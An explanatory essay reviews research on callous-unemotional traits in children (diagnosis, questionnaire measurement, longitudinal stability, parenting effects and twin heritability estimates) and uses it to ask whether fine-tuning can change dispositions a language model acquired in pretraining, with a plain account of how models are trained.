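# Can later training repair dispositions set early? Evidence from callous-unemotional traits in children, and what it suggests about fine-tuning AI models

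## The traits, the training of models, and the question

Callous-unemotional (CU) traits are a lasting pattern of little guilt, little empathy, shallow emotion and little concern about one's own performance. Psychologists study them mainly in children and adolescents with conduct problems (aggression, rule-breaking, lying and defiance). Frick and Kemp (2020), in *Conduct Disorders and Empathy Development*, report that researchers can measure the traits reliably in two-year-olds. Much of a child's schooling and nearly all therapy therefore come after the pattern has begun to form.

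Developers of AI language models face a similar problem. They first train a model on a vast body of text and only afterwards train it to behave well. In both fields, the question is whether corrective training can change a disposition that is already in place, or whether it changes only visible behavior. A disposition here is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across situations. The term implies nothing about inner feeling, so it can apply to a child or a model.

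### What the traits look like

In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association added CU traits to DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, as a specifier called "limited prosocial emotions". A specifier is a note that a clinician attaches to a diagnosis, in this case conduct disorder. The four criteria are lack of remorse or guilt; callous lack of empathy; lack of concern about performance at school or in other important activities; and shallow or deficient affect (the emotion a person shows). According to *Limited prosocial emotions (LPE) specifier in conduct disorder and offending behavior*, a young person must meet at least two of these for at least 12 months, across several relationships and settings. A girl who is cold only towards her stepfather, or only in the months after a death in the family, does not qualify. Frick (2022), in *Some critical considerations in applying the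 construct of psychopathy*, points out that the World Health Organization's ICD-11 contains a similar specifier, with reduced sensitivity to punishment as a fifth symptom.

Most research relies on a questionnaire, the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU). A parent, a teacher or the young person rates 24 statements from 0 (not at all true) to 3 (definitely true), for a total between 0 and 72. Half the statements describe warmth or effort, and researchers reverse the scores on those. *Punishment and Reward Sensitivity in Risk-Taking as Potential Mechanisms* describes a four-item version for 11-year-olds that comes close to one item per DSM-5 criterion. The items are "I feel bad or guilty when I have done something wrong" (guilt), "I am concerned about the feelings of others" (empathy), "I care about how well I do at school" (performance) and "I do not show my emotions to others" (shallow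 affect). A child who agrees with the last statement and rejects the other three scores high.

The items about hiding emotion are the weak part of the ICU. Across studies, scores on them correlate at only 0.05 with psychological and behavioural outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The ICU total and the other two subscales, callousness and uncaring, correlate at 0.29 to 0.35. A reserved child is therefore hardly more likely than an open one to harm anybody, and a fall in the ICU total could come partly from items that are barely related to outcomes. The score also depends on who fills in the form. Clinicians who want more than a rating can use an interview, the Clinical Assessment of Prosocial Emotions, and ask for specific examples from different situations and relationships. *Validation of the Clinical Assessment of Prosocial Emotions (CAPE)* (Wolters, Eichler and Kratz,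 2026) sets out a plan to test a German version against the ICU.

### The traits and conduct problems

CU traits and conduct disorder overlap but are distinct. Conduct disorder is diagnosed from behaviour. As *Cultivating conscience* summarises the rules, a child must have shown at least three of 15 listed behaviours in the past year, and the behaviour must seriously impair life at home, at school or at work. The list covers aggression to people and animals, destruction of property, deceit or theft, and serious rule violations such as running away, but not how the child feels about these acts.

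Children with the same diagnosis can have different underlying problems. Frick and Kemp separate children whose trouble starts in adolescence, often as an exaggerated form of ordinary rebellion, from those whose trouble starts earlier. Most early starters react too strongly. They hit in anger, tend to see provocation where none exists, and often feel distressed afterwards about what they did. The other 25 to 30 per cent of early starters have raised CU traits and show little distress about how their behaviour affects others. Two boys can therefore be equally aggressive but differ in nearly everything a therapist would want to work on.

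Estimates of how common the traits are vary widely. *The Interplay between Fear Reactivity and Callous–Unemotional Traits* reports that about 3.2 per cent of young people worldwide have conduct disorder, and that 12 to 46 per cent of those who do have significant CU traits. Some of the spread comes from the setting. Wolters and colleagues cite 21.6 per cent in an outpatient sample and 60 per cent in a detention centre. In the general community, surveys collected in *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct* found high CU scores in 32 to 46 per cent of young people with conduct disorder and 2.9 to 7 per cent of those without it. One of the surveys found conduct disorder in 2 per cent of children. At that rate, a thousand children would include about 20 with the disorder, six to nine of them with high CU scores, and at least 28 others with high scores but without the disorder.

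According to *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms*, those 28 young people had persistent CU traits but no symptoms of conduct disorder, and they functioned well. They may be unusual. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, note that disruptive behaviour typically accompanies CU traits that stay high for years. Still, good conduct is evidently possible without much guilt or empathy, and a treatment might improve a child's conduct while leaving both low.

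The traits also affect how well correction works. Frick describes how concern for others ordinarily develops. Very young children become upset when they hear another child cry, well before they can work out what that child is thinking. They find this unpleasant, so they learn to avoid upsetting others, and in the process they learn to take another person's point of view. Unease about punishment helps guilt develop in a similar way. A child with a fearless temperament reacts weakly to both other people's distress and punishment, and so learns less from each.

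Brain imaging partly fits this account. Viding and McCrory review several studies in which the amygdala, a region that processes emotional signals, was less active in children with conduct problems and CU traits than in other children when they looked at fearful faces. The evidence on punishment is less specific to CU traits, since later studies suggest that trouble learning from reward and punishment is common among children with conduct problems, whether or not they have CU traits. Scientific American's *What If We Could Treat Psychopathy in Childhood?* gives an example of the emotional side. A boy, called Alex in the article, hurt other children so often that his preschool almost expelled him. He recalls that when he hit his mother and she said "ow", he did not think it was a real "ow".

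### Psychopathy and the word "trait"

Psychopathy is a personality disorder of adults. Researchers disagree about its boundaries, but most descriptions combine a manipulative manner, impulsive or antisocial behaviour, and an emotional core of little guilt and empathy. CU traits correspond to that emotional core, and children who have them are more likely to develop psychopathy later. Scientific American reports that around half never do, while *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* says most never do. Both may be right, because the share depends on what score counts as high and how long researchers follow the children.

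Viding and McCrory call it "inappropriate (and inaccurate)" to label any child a psychopath. People use the word for intractable, often violent criminals, but the features that resemble psychopathy in children are not fixed at that age. Clinicians also generally reserve diagnoses of personality disorder for adults. Frick, who has worked on these traits for decades, adds that psychopathy has worse connotations than most psychiatric terms, and warns that calling something a dimension of psychopathy may itself do harm.

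The word "trait" misleads more subtly, because it suggests something permanent. In *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*, Pisano, Muratori and colleagues (2017) prefer "CU behaviours" for very young children, because there is less evidence that the pattern is stable at that age. They note that some children who show it at a first assessment later stop showing it. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, an analysis of ninth graders, found that the traits run along a continuum, like height, rather than marking off a separate kind of child, so researchers have to choose where to draw the line between "high" and "normal". The paper also cautions that a term such as "high-risk group" makes a condition sound more enduring than it is.

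Alex was committing armed robberies in high school. At 25 he had held a job for four years and had apologised to his mother many times. He and his mother credit a respected employer who took him on, but he had also grown older. One case cannot show how much each of these contributed, or how often such a change happens.

### Primary and secondary CU traits

Researchers divide CU traits into two variants, which can look alike from outside. Primary CU traits go with low anxiety, and researchers usually hypothesize that they have strong genetic roots. Secondary CU traits go with high anxiety, and many researchers regard them as a response to adversity such as abuse, in which a child who has been hurt repeatedly stops reacting. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, found some support for this view in twins. As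 anxiety rose, individual experience accounted for more of the differences in the twins' CU traits.

Studies differ in how they separate primary from secondary callous-unemotional traits. Most sort children by anxiety alone, and few have looked at traumatic events. Wolters and colleagues plan to require both high anxiety and at least two potentially traumatic experiences to classify a case as secondary. A child who has been exposed to violence but has little anxiety could therefore be classified differently in different studies. The distinction matters for repair because a disposition that formed as a defence might need different treatment from one that came from temperament.

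### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of setting them. Developers run enormous quantities of text through the model, which predicts the next word or fragment of a word at each point. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model can produce fluent text on most subjects and in most voices, including a patient teacher's and a swindler's. The result, called a base model, continues text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

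Fine-tuning, also called post-training, is the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers assemble requests paired with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. They do this by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each word of the example answers and reducing the total. A word given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the answers least like what the model currently produces count most.

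Reinforcement learning replaces example answers with scores. The model writes its own answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics or programming a computer can often check the answer and supply the score. For manners and morals the score usually goes back to human judgement. People choose the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score new ones. Developers then train the main model to maximise

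reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had when this stage began, and β sets how heavily the movement counts. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It also holds the model close to its earlier self, by design. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same pairs of answers and does without the separate reward model.

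In ordinary fine-tuning, all of these stages adjust the same weights. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced and can change any of them.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's value as the position behind its answers to questions that call for judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than questions of fact, such as what the current immigration rate is. To measure it, the researchers put 550 questions on 11 topics to each model, drew five answers to each question, and had another model, GPT-4o, classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The model's value on a topic is the average over its answers, expressed as a probability for each of the three positions. For instance, after they fine-tuned a small model from Meta's Llama 3 family on real conversations with a chatbot, the probability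 of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38.

Saying that a model has a value in this sense summarises many of its answers and implies nothing about belief or feeling. A disposition is somewhat more than what Bhatia and colleagues measured, because it should also show when nobody asks the model for an opinion, for example while it is carrying out a task for a user. They also studied only post-training, and left open how much of a model's values came from pretraining.

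### Five tests of repair

People who discuss model training often compare it to childhood, largely because both involve a long formative period that no one fully controls, followed by a shorter and more deliberate effort at correction. Engineers also took the word "reinforcement" from the psychology of learning. Child psychology has decades of follow-up research, whereas language models as the public knows them are only a few years old. Several published arguments rely on this comparison, but a similar order of events does not show that the underlying mechanisms are the same.

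Before any comparison, "repair" needs a meaning. Take an eight-year-old who grabs what he wants from classmates and shoves those who object.

If a boy stops shoving other children to get the ball, his conduct has improved. He may have come to care about them, or he may have noticed that the teacher is watching and that asking gets him the ball sooner.

The disposition itself changes if the child begins to care whether he hurts people. For example, he gives a toy back when he sees its owner crying, even with no adult in the room and no reward for doing it.

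A child reaches the normal range if a new teacher could not pick him out from the class by his behavior. A boy who used to shove other children ten times a day and now does so four times has improved a great deal, but a new teacher would still pick him out within a morning.

The change lasts if he is still gentle the following year, long after his parents have taken the sticker chart off the fridge.

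It holds in new settings if he behaves the same way at his grandmother's house and at football practice, among people who took no part in the treatment.

A treatment can pass some of these tests and fail others. Tomlinson and colleagues, summing up earlier trials, write that standard treatments help children with conduct problems and CU traits but do not bring their behaviour into the normal range. In one trial of an adapted treatment, children with secondary traits improved faster but lost their gains sooner. The test of disposition is the hardest to apply. Viding and McCrory ask whether children who behave better now process other people's emotions differently or have found some way to compensate. They consider the question open and say that answering it will take studies that follow the same children over time. Ratings of problem behaviour alone could not answer it, because they would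 fall in either case.

There is no population of ordinary models to define a normal range, so a model must be compared with something else. One candidate is a similar model that never had the unwanted training.

### Randomised trials and effect sizes

Families tend to seek help when a child's problems are at their worst, and many children would improve somewhat from that point without treatment. Parents who finish a programme may also differ from those who drop out. A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers assign families by chance either to the treatment or to a comparison group that gets something else or waits. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so a difference at the end that is too large to be luck is evidence that the treatment had an effect.

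To compare trials that used different questionnaires, researchers calculate an effect size, d. This is the difference between the treated and untreated groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If treated children end with an average ICU score of 30, untreated children end with 34, and the standard deviation is 8, then d is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average treated child does better than about 69 per cent of untreated children.

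An effect size measures the difference between two groups, not how far the treated group remains from the normal range. If the children in this example had started two standard deviations above the average for their age, and the untreated group had stayed there, the treated group would still be one and a half standard deviations above average.

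## Follow-up studies of children over time

Children with high CU traits can change without treatment. When researchers measure the same children again years later, they find considerable change in the scores, partly because the traits have changed and partly because of measurement error in the questionnaires. A treatment can count as repair only if scores improve more than they would have without it.

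### Rank order, group average and individual paths

Rank-order stability is how far children keep their position relative to others, and researchers express it as a correlation between two measurements. If every child in a class loses five points on the ICU in a year, the order does not change, so the correlation is 1, even though every child now appears warmer. If half the class instead rises by five points and the other half falls by five, the class average stays the same even though every child's score has changed.

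Parents and therapists care most about how a particular child changes over time. This is also the hardest thing to measure, because a child's score on any one day depends a lot on chance.

### What mothers reported at 7, 9, 12 and 16

The Twins Early Development Study recruited twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs, mainly to separate genetic from environmental influences. The ratings also show how far the children kept the same rank relative to one another as they grew up. At each age the mother scored seven statements from 0 to 2, for a total of up to 14. The statements covered, for example, whether the child was considerate of other people's feelings and felt guilty after doing something wrong.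 Many families missed a round, and the study had ratings of both twins for 7,716 pairs at age 7 and for 5,089 at age 16.

The correlations between ages were as follows.

| | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 7 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Age 9 | | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Age 12 | | | 0.41 |

The correlations fall surprisingly slowly as the gap between measurements lengthens. If children's scores depended only on their scores two years earlier, the correlations would multiply, so a correlation of 0.41 over two years would become 0.17 over four and about 0.02 over nine. The actual correlation over nine years was 0.31. Something about these children, or about how their mothers saw them, evidently lasted from age 7 to 16 despite a lot of short-term change.

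Takahashi and colleagues call the traits "fairly stable" on this evidence, which is reasonable for a group but is little help in predicting any one child's score. Among 1,000 children whose scores follow a bell curve, 100 are in the top tenth at age 7. If early scores had no bearing on later ones, 10 of those 100 would be in the top tenth at 16. With a correlation of 0.31, about 22 would be, and different children would have replaced the other 78. These numbers are approximate because real scores bunch towards the low end of the scale. A programme that enrolled the top tenth at 7 and measured only how many were still there at 16 could therefore appear to have a 78 per cent success rate even if it had no effect.

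The average score fell from 3.07 at age 7 to 2.33 at 12, then rose slightly to 2.61 at 16. Part of that rise may come from the questionnaire, because at 16 three of the seven statements had four possible answers instead of three, and the researchers had to rescale them. However, *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* cites other research that also points to a rise in the middle teens, with 14- and 15-year-olds scoring by far the highest. A 15-year-old who seems to have grown colder may therefore be following a common pattern for that age.

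Takahashi and colleagues also estimated how much the children's long-term trends differed. The average trend fell by 0.66 points over ten years, but the standard deviation of the slopes was about 1.1 points. If the slopes follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of the children trended upward.

A decline in callous-unemotional scores can have more than one explanation. Teenagers get better at planning and become more sensitive to what others think of them. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that these abilities could bring a real change in how a young person understands other people's feelings, or could merely help mask a disposition that is still there.

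### How measurement error hides stability

Random errors in questionnaire scores make children's rank order look less stable than it is, just as a bathroom scale that was off by a random few kilos each morning would make people's weights seem to change when they hadn't. Frick and Ray (2015), in *Evaluating Callous-Unemotional Traits as a Personality Construct*, explain that older questionnaires for CU traits were especially prone to this problem because many had only four or six items, often with three possible answers, and most children scored near one end of the range.

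Psychologists can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the two measurements' reliabilities multiplied together. Reliability here is the share of the differences in scores that is not random error. For the mothers' ratings it was 0.75 at age 7 and 0.82 at 16, so the correction gives

0.31 ÷ √(0.75 × 0.82) ≈ 0.40

With a correlation of 0.40, about 27 of the hundred children would still be in the top tenth at 16, rather than 22. Noise therefore explains some, but far from all, of the movement.

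The correction is rough. It uses reliabilities based on how well the seven answers agree on a single occasion. If a mother fills in the form after a bad week, all seven answers may be harsher, and the formula does not count that as error. However, the same mother answered every time, so if she decided early on that one twin was the cold one, her settled opinion would raise the correlation whether or not the child had changed.

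A Swedish study avoided the second problem by adding a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Truedsson, Fawcett and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Callous-Unemotional Traits on Adolescent Positive and Negative Emotional Reactivity*, showed pleasant and unpleasant pictures to 100 adolescents aged 15 to 17 while an eye tracker recorded their pupils, which widen with emotional arousal. Both kinds of picture produced less widening in adolescents whose parents and teachers had rated them higher on CU traits at 12 to 15. The same was true of those rated low on kind and helpful behaviour at 8 or 9, although only 68 of the adolescents had ratings from that age. This suggests that the adults who rated the younger children had noticed a real difference in how they reacted, and that some of it lasted.

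### Why other studies report anything from 0.27 to 0.84

Truedsson and colleagues report that published stability correlations for CU traits range from 0.27 to 0.84. With a correlation of 0.27, about a fifth of the children who scored in the top tenth at the first measurement would still be there at the second, compared with about three-fifths with a correlation of 0.84.

Differences in the time between assessments explain part of the spread in these correlations. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Child Problematic Trait Inventory*, a study of Chinese children, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 over a single year. The researchers used a statistical model that removes much of the measurement error, which also raises the correlations. Their questionnaire covered a broader range of psychopathic traits than callous-unemotional traits alone.

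The choice of rater matters at least as much. In the Swedish study, parents' and teachers' ratings of the same 8- and 9-year-olds at the same stage had a correlation of only 0.31, as low as that between English and Welsh mothers' own ratings nine years apart. By ages 12 to 15, when parents and teachers used the ICU, the correlation had risen to 0.59. A study that uses a parent's ratings at the start and a teacher's at the end will therefore find low stability even in children who have not changed.

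Stability can also depend on the sample. In a detention centre where nearly everyone scores high, a shift of two or three points can move a boy past half the others, though it would hardly change his rank in an ordinary school. Even so, *Stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in at-risk adolescents* cites a study of 1,216 adolescents arrested for the first time, in which CU traits were about as stable over three years as in the general community. Their scores also tended to decline at older ages.

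Age may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. *Comparing the Stability of Psychopathy Scores in Adolescents versus Adults* (2016) followed 202 offenders with an average age of about 16 and 134 with an average age of about 27. Over two years, total scores on the Psychopathy Checklist, the leading measure of adult psychopathy, correlated at 0.33 in the adolescents and 0.71 in the adults. *The Stability of Psychopathy Across Adolescence* (Lynam, Charnigo and colleagues, 2009) used data on more than 1,500 Pittsburgh boys aged 7 to 17. It looked for a drop in the stability of psychopathic traits in the late teens and found none. The boys' rank order was fairly stable over both short and long intervals, and their average score hardly changed.

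The two findings can be reconciled, because Lynam and colleagues compared younger boys with older boys, whereas the other team compared adolescents with adults. Psychopathic traits could be moderately stable throughout childhood and adolescence and then become more stable in the twenties. If so, there would be more room for change before adulthood, but a less stable rank order does not show that anyone knows how to reduce these traits in a child.

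### Children who rise, fall or stay the same

Fontaine and colleagues used teachers' ratings of 9,461 children in the same twin cohort at ages 7, 9 and 12. They sorted the children into four groups by whether their CU traits stayed high, stayed low, rose or fell.

Conduct problems tend to rise and fall with CU traits. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* summarises a study by Fanti and colleagues of community children at roughly the same ages. Children whose CU traits rose also developed more conduct problems, and those whose traits fell developed fewer. Klingzell and colleagues found similar rising and falling groups among preschoolers, along with children whose conduct problems stayed high while their CU traits stayed low. Fontaine's team had also found children whose conduct problems persisted even as their CU traits fell,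 so greater concern for others does not guarantee better behaviour.

These groups are partly a product of the method. The software groups children with similar paths, and it can produce distinct groups even when children differ only by degree, as they do on CU traits. With only three measurements, a child whose first rating was too high will also appear to have improved. The trajectory studies are good evidence that children follow different paths, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four kinds of path or that a particular child belongs to one of them.

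### From adolescence into adulthood

In *Predictive validity of callous unemotional traits measured in early adolescence*, researchers measured CU traits in seventh grade, at about age 12 or 13, and followed the pupils until two years after high school. The traits predicted general delinquency, juvenile and adult arrests, and the symptoms and diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder, even after the researchers controlled for conduct problems and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The traits did not improve the prediction of self-reported serious crimes.

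Predicting trouble is easier than predicting psychopathy. Scientific American, citing long-term studies it does not name, reports that around half of children with CU traits never progress to psychopathy. *Possible Interventions* gives a similar figure in more detail. Of the 20 per cent whose mothers rated them highest on psychopathic traits at age 13, half met the criteria for psychopathy at 24, compared with very few of those with low scores.

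That figure is hard to believe. Half of a fifth is a tenth, so at least 10 per cent of the sample would have had to qualify as psychopaths at 24, while Scientific American itself puts severe psychopathy at around 1 per cent of the general population. The rate could well be higher among boys from a troubled city, and the researchers may have used a low threshold, but these factors would have to account for a tenfold difference.

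Ratings at 13 would also have to predict adult psychopathy very accurately for "around half" to be right. Suppose their correlation with psychopathy at 24 were 0.31, the same as for the twins between 7 and 16. If 10 per cent of all adults met the threshold for psychopathy, about 19 per cent of those who scored in the top fifth at 13 would meet it. If only 1 per cent of adults met it, the share would be between 2 and 3 per cent. So "most never do" is a much safer summary than "around half", at least for high-scoring children in the general population. Children in clinics, who often combine high traits with severe conduct disorder, may face a higher risk.

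Lynam and colleagues followed 271 boys from age 13 to 24 and found that early psychopathic traits predicted adult scores on the Psychopathy Checklist. The link was weaker for the emotional core of psychopathy, the part closest to CU traits, than for antisocial and irresponsible behaviour.

In *Long-term stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in former at-risk adolescents*, Hachtel, Jenkel and colleagues (2025) studied a more troubled group, young people in Swiss welfare and juvenile justice institutions. They compared 143 participants' questionnaire answers at an average age of about 15 and a half with their answers ten years later. CU scores at the two ages correlated at about 0.39, and the average score fell by a small-to-medium amount (d = 0.40).

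To judge individual paths, Hachtel and colleagues asked whether each person's score had moved further than measurement error could plausibly explain. They multiplied the standard deviation by √(2 × (1 − reliability)), which gives the typical size of a chance difference between two scores, and then by 1.96, a margin that chance alone exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. For CU traits the calculation was

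1.96 × 2.08 × √(2 × 0.30) ≈ 3.16 points

By this standard, 30 people's scores fell, 6 people's rose and 107 people's did not reliably change. But 3.16 points is one and a half standard deviations, so a man could become noticeably kinder and still count among the 107. It is encouraging that five times as many scores fell as rose, but the original study had 592 participants, and those who answered a questionnaire ten years later may have been the ones whose lives had gone better.

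### Parental warmth, harshness and the child's effect on the parent

Researchers studying why CU traits decline in some children have looked mostly at parenting. *Possible Interventions* cites several follow-up studies in which parental warmth, praise and positive involvement predicted the level of CU traits and later change in them. The evidence on harsh parenting is more mixed. Some studies found that strict or inconsistent parenting came before higher CU traits, while others found that the traits came before strict parenting.

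A child's own behavior could produce this pattern. Suppose a father sends his daughter to her room and then takes away her phone, and she shrugs both times. He punishes her more harshly the next time. He also has fewer occasions to praise her, and he stops doing so because she seems not to care. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth* (Squillaci and Benoit, 2021), a review of 52 studies, describes influence in both directions. Cold, harsh and inconsistent parenting helps to maintain the traits, while children with the traits draw more negative responses from their parents and give them less to reward.

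Studies of identical twins can help test this, because the twins have the same genes and usually the same home. If a mother is harsher with one twin than with the other, neither genes nor the general family situation can easily explain a difference in their CU traits. Takahashi and colleagues discuss two such studies. In one, the twin who received harsher treatment had more CU traits and the twin who received more warmth had fewer. But the researchers measured parenting and traits at the same time, so the mother may have been reacting to an existing difference. In the other, researchers followed twins over time, accounted for how much they differed at the start, and found no effect of harsh parenting on later CU traits. This is evidence against harshness as a major cause, but it does not show whether warmth helps.

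*Possible Interventions* describes a study by O'Connor and colleagues, who observed adolescents and parents discussing subjects they disagreed about. Adolescents with high CU traits showed more anger and irritation than others, but their parents were no less warm and no more irritable than other parents. Any effect of the child on the parent may build up over years, or appear mainly at home when nobody is observing.

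Warmth may also affect how aggressively a young person with CU traits behaves. In *Callous‐Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, Thomson, James and colleagues (2026) followed 148 adolescents with conduct disorder for six months. Where mothers were low in warmth, adolescents who scored ten points higher on the ICU at the start scored about two points higher on planned, goal-directed aggression at the end, after allowing for earlier aggression. That is a large difference, since the average aggression score was also about two. Where mothers were warm, CU traits did not predict more of this aggression. Mothers' hostility strengthened the link, while fathers' behaviour made no clear difference.

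If warmth really has this effect, it could improve conduct without changing the disposition. But the adolescents described their mothers' warmth only at the end of the six months, when they also reported their own aggression. A boy's aggression during those months, such as threatening people for money, might have made his mother colder.

Lynam and other colleagues also found a less hopeful result among the 271 boys they followed to age 24. Physical punishment and delinquent friends were linked to change mainly in boys with low levels of psychopathic traits at 13. Boys with high levels tended to keep them whatever their circumstances.

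### Stability without intervention

All of these studies follow children under the conditions in which they already live. A boy who scores high at 7, 9, 12 and 16 may have met much the same responses from adults throughout, so his scores cannot show what would have happened if somebody had taught those adults to respond differently. Similarly, short sight persists for years in children who have no glasses, but this is not evidence that glasses would not help them.

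The same limit applies when callousness falls. Some of the Swiss adolescents may have grown less callous because of the care they received, and others because they got older, found work or left a violent home. Because they were not randomly assigned to these experiences, a fall in ordinary life does not show that a programme could produce the same fall in children whose callousness would otherwise have stayed high.

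## Twin and adoption studies

Most children are raised by the parents who gave them their genes. If a boy with high CU traits has a cold father, he may have inherited his father's temperament, reacted to his father's coldness, or both. Following him for longer will not separate these explanations, but studies of twins and adopted children partly can. Their results matter for treatment because many people assume that a largely genetic trait cannot change.

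### How the twin method works

Identical twins have virtually the same DNA, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins resemble each other in CU traits more than fraternal twins do, their greater genetic similarity is the likely reason.

The method divides the differences between children into three parts. The first is genetic, and its share of the total is called heritability. The second, the shared environment, is anything other than genes that makes twins in one family alike, such as their neighbourhood or their parents' general warmth. The third, the nonshared environment, is whatever makes them differ, such as separate friends or an illness only one had. It also includes measurement error, since random mistakes on a questionnaire make twins' scores differ.

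In terms of these parts, the correlations between twins are

identical twins = genetic part + shared environment

fraternal twins = half the genetic part + shared environment

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half the genetic part, so doubling the gap between the correlations gives the heritability. In the mothers' ratings of seven-year-olds from the Twins Early Development Study, Takahashi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins. Therefore

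heritability = 2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.60

shared environment = 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05

nonshared environment and error = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35

About 60 per cent of the variation in these children's scores was associated with genetic differences. This figure applies to variation across the group, so it cannot be used to divide one girl's score of 10 into six points from her genes and four from her upbringing.

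Researchers now usually estimate the three parts with software that fits all the data at once. For the same seven-year-olds, Takahashi and colleagues' fitted values were 0.655, 0.015 and 0.330, close to the values calculated by hand.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The most disputed assumption is that families treat fraternal twins as similarly as identical twins in ways that affect the trait. Identical twins may share more friends and spend more time together. If this raised their correlation for callousness from 0.60 to 0.65, the estimated heritability would be 0.60 when the true value was 0.50, because the formula doubles any error in the difference between the identical and fraternal correlations.

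Parents' choice of partner can cause the opposite error. If callous people tend to have children with each other, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes. This shrinks the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations, so the method underestimates heritability and overestimates the effect of the shared environment.

Genes may also act in combination. Identical twins share every combination, but fraternal twins share few of the complicated ones. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (Viding, Price and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of correlations of 0.80 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, which the formula turns into a heritability of 120 per cent. Heritability cannot exceed the identical-twin correlation, so researchers would cap it at 80 per cent and fit a different model.

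Raters can also distort the result. A mother who thinks of one fraternal twin as "the kind one" may exaggerate the difference between them, which lowers their correlation and inflates heritability. If she rates both twins too generously, the added similarity in their scores looks like an effect of shared environment.

Even a correctly calculated heritability estimate can include environmental effects. Suppose fearless toddlers provoke harsh punishment, which makes them more callous. Identical twins would provoke similar punishment, so a twin study would attribute its effect to genes, although a therapist could prevent that effect by helping the parents respond differently.

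Researchers can check twin estimates by looking for genetic influence directly in DNA. Viding and colleagues tested whether, among 2,930 unrelated children (one from each twin pair), those who shared slightly more common genetic variants also had more similar CU ratings from their teachers. This method put heritability at 7 per cent, against 64 per cent from the twin method in the same sample. They say the true DNA figure is probably below 20 per cent, but the standard error is 12 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 31 per cent, which is still less than half the twin estimate.

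The twin estimate could still be right despite the gap, because the DNA method misses rare variants and genes that act in combination. Combinations probably don't explain the gap, since the correlation between fraternal twins (0.31) was almost exactly half that between identical twins (0.63). The DNA method can detect genetic influence: for height, it accounted for 42 per cent of the variation, against a twin estimate of 80 per cent. Viding and colleagues think the twin estimates are sound, but could not explain why so much was missing for CU traits. They also tested 1.7 million variants individually and found none that passed the standard threshold for a link with the traits.

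### Estimates at different ages

Takahashi and colleagues cite reviews in which genetic differences account for 36 to 78 per cent of the variation in young people's CU traits. The balance between genetic and environmental influences changed with age even within their own cohort, where the same mothers rated the children each time. Applying the formula to the correlations at each age gives the following results.

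| Age | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Nonshared environment and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The estimate for shared environment was six times as large at 9 as at 7, but the influence of family life probably did not grow that much in two years. Fewer than half as many pairs took part at 9, so some of the change may come from which families took part.

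The lowest heritability estimate comes from younger children. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) used preschool teachers' ratings of 1,189 Swedish children and attributed 25 per cent of the variation in CU traits to genes and 48 per cent to the shared environment. Homes and preschools may matter more at that age, when children have little say in where they spend their time. But if the same teacher rated both twins, her strictness would also have made their scores more alike.

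*Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits* (Henry, Pingault and colleagues, 2015) analysed parents' answers to the ICU for 5,092 twin pairs aged 16. The variation common to the items was 58 per cent heritable, and the shared environment accounted for another 26 per cent. The genetic influences on hiding emotion were mostly separate from those on callousness and lack of care, which is another reason to doubt that the items about hiding emotion measure the same thing as the rest of the questionnaire.

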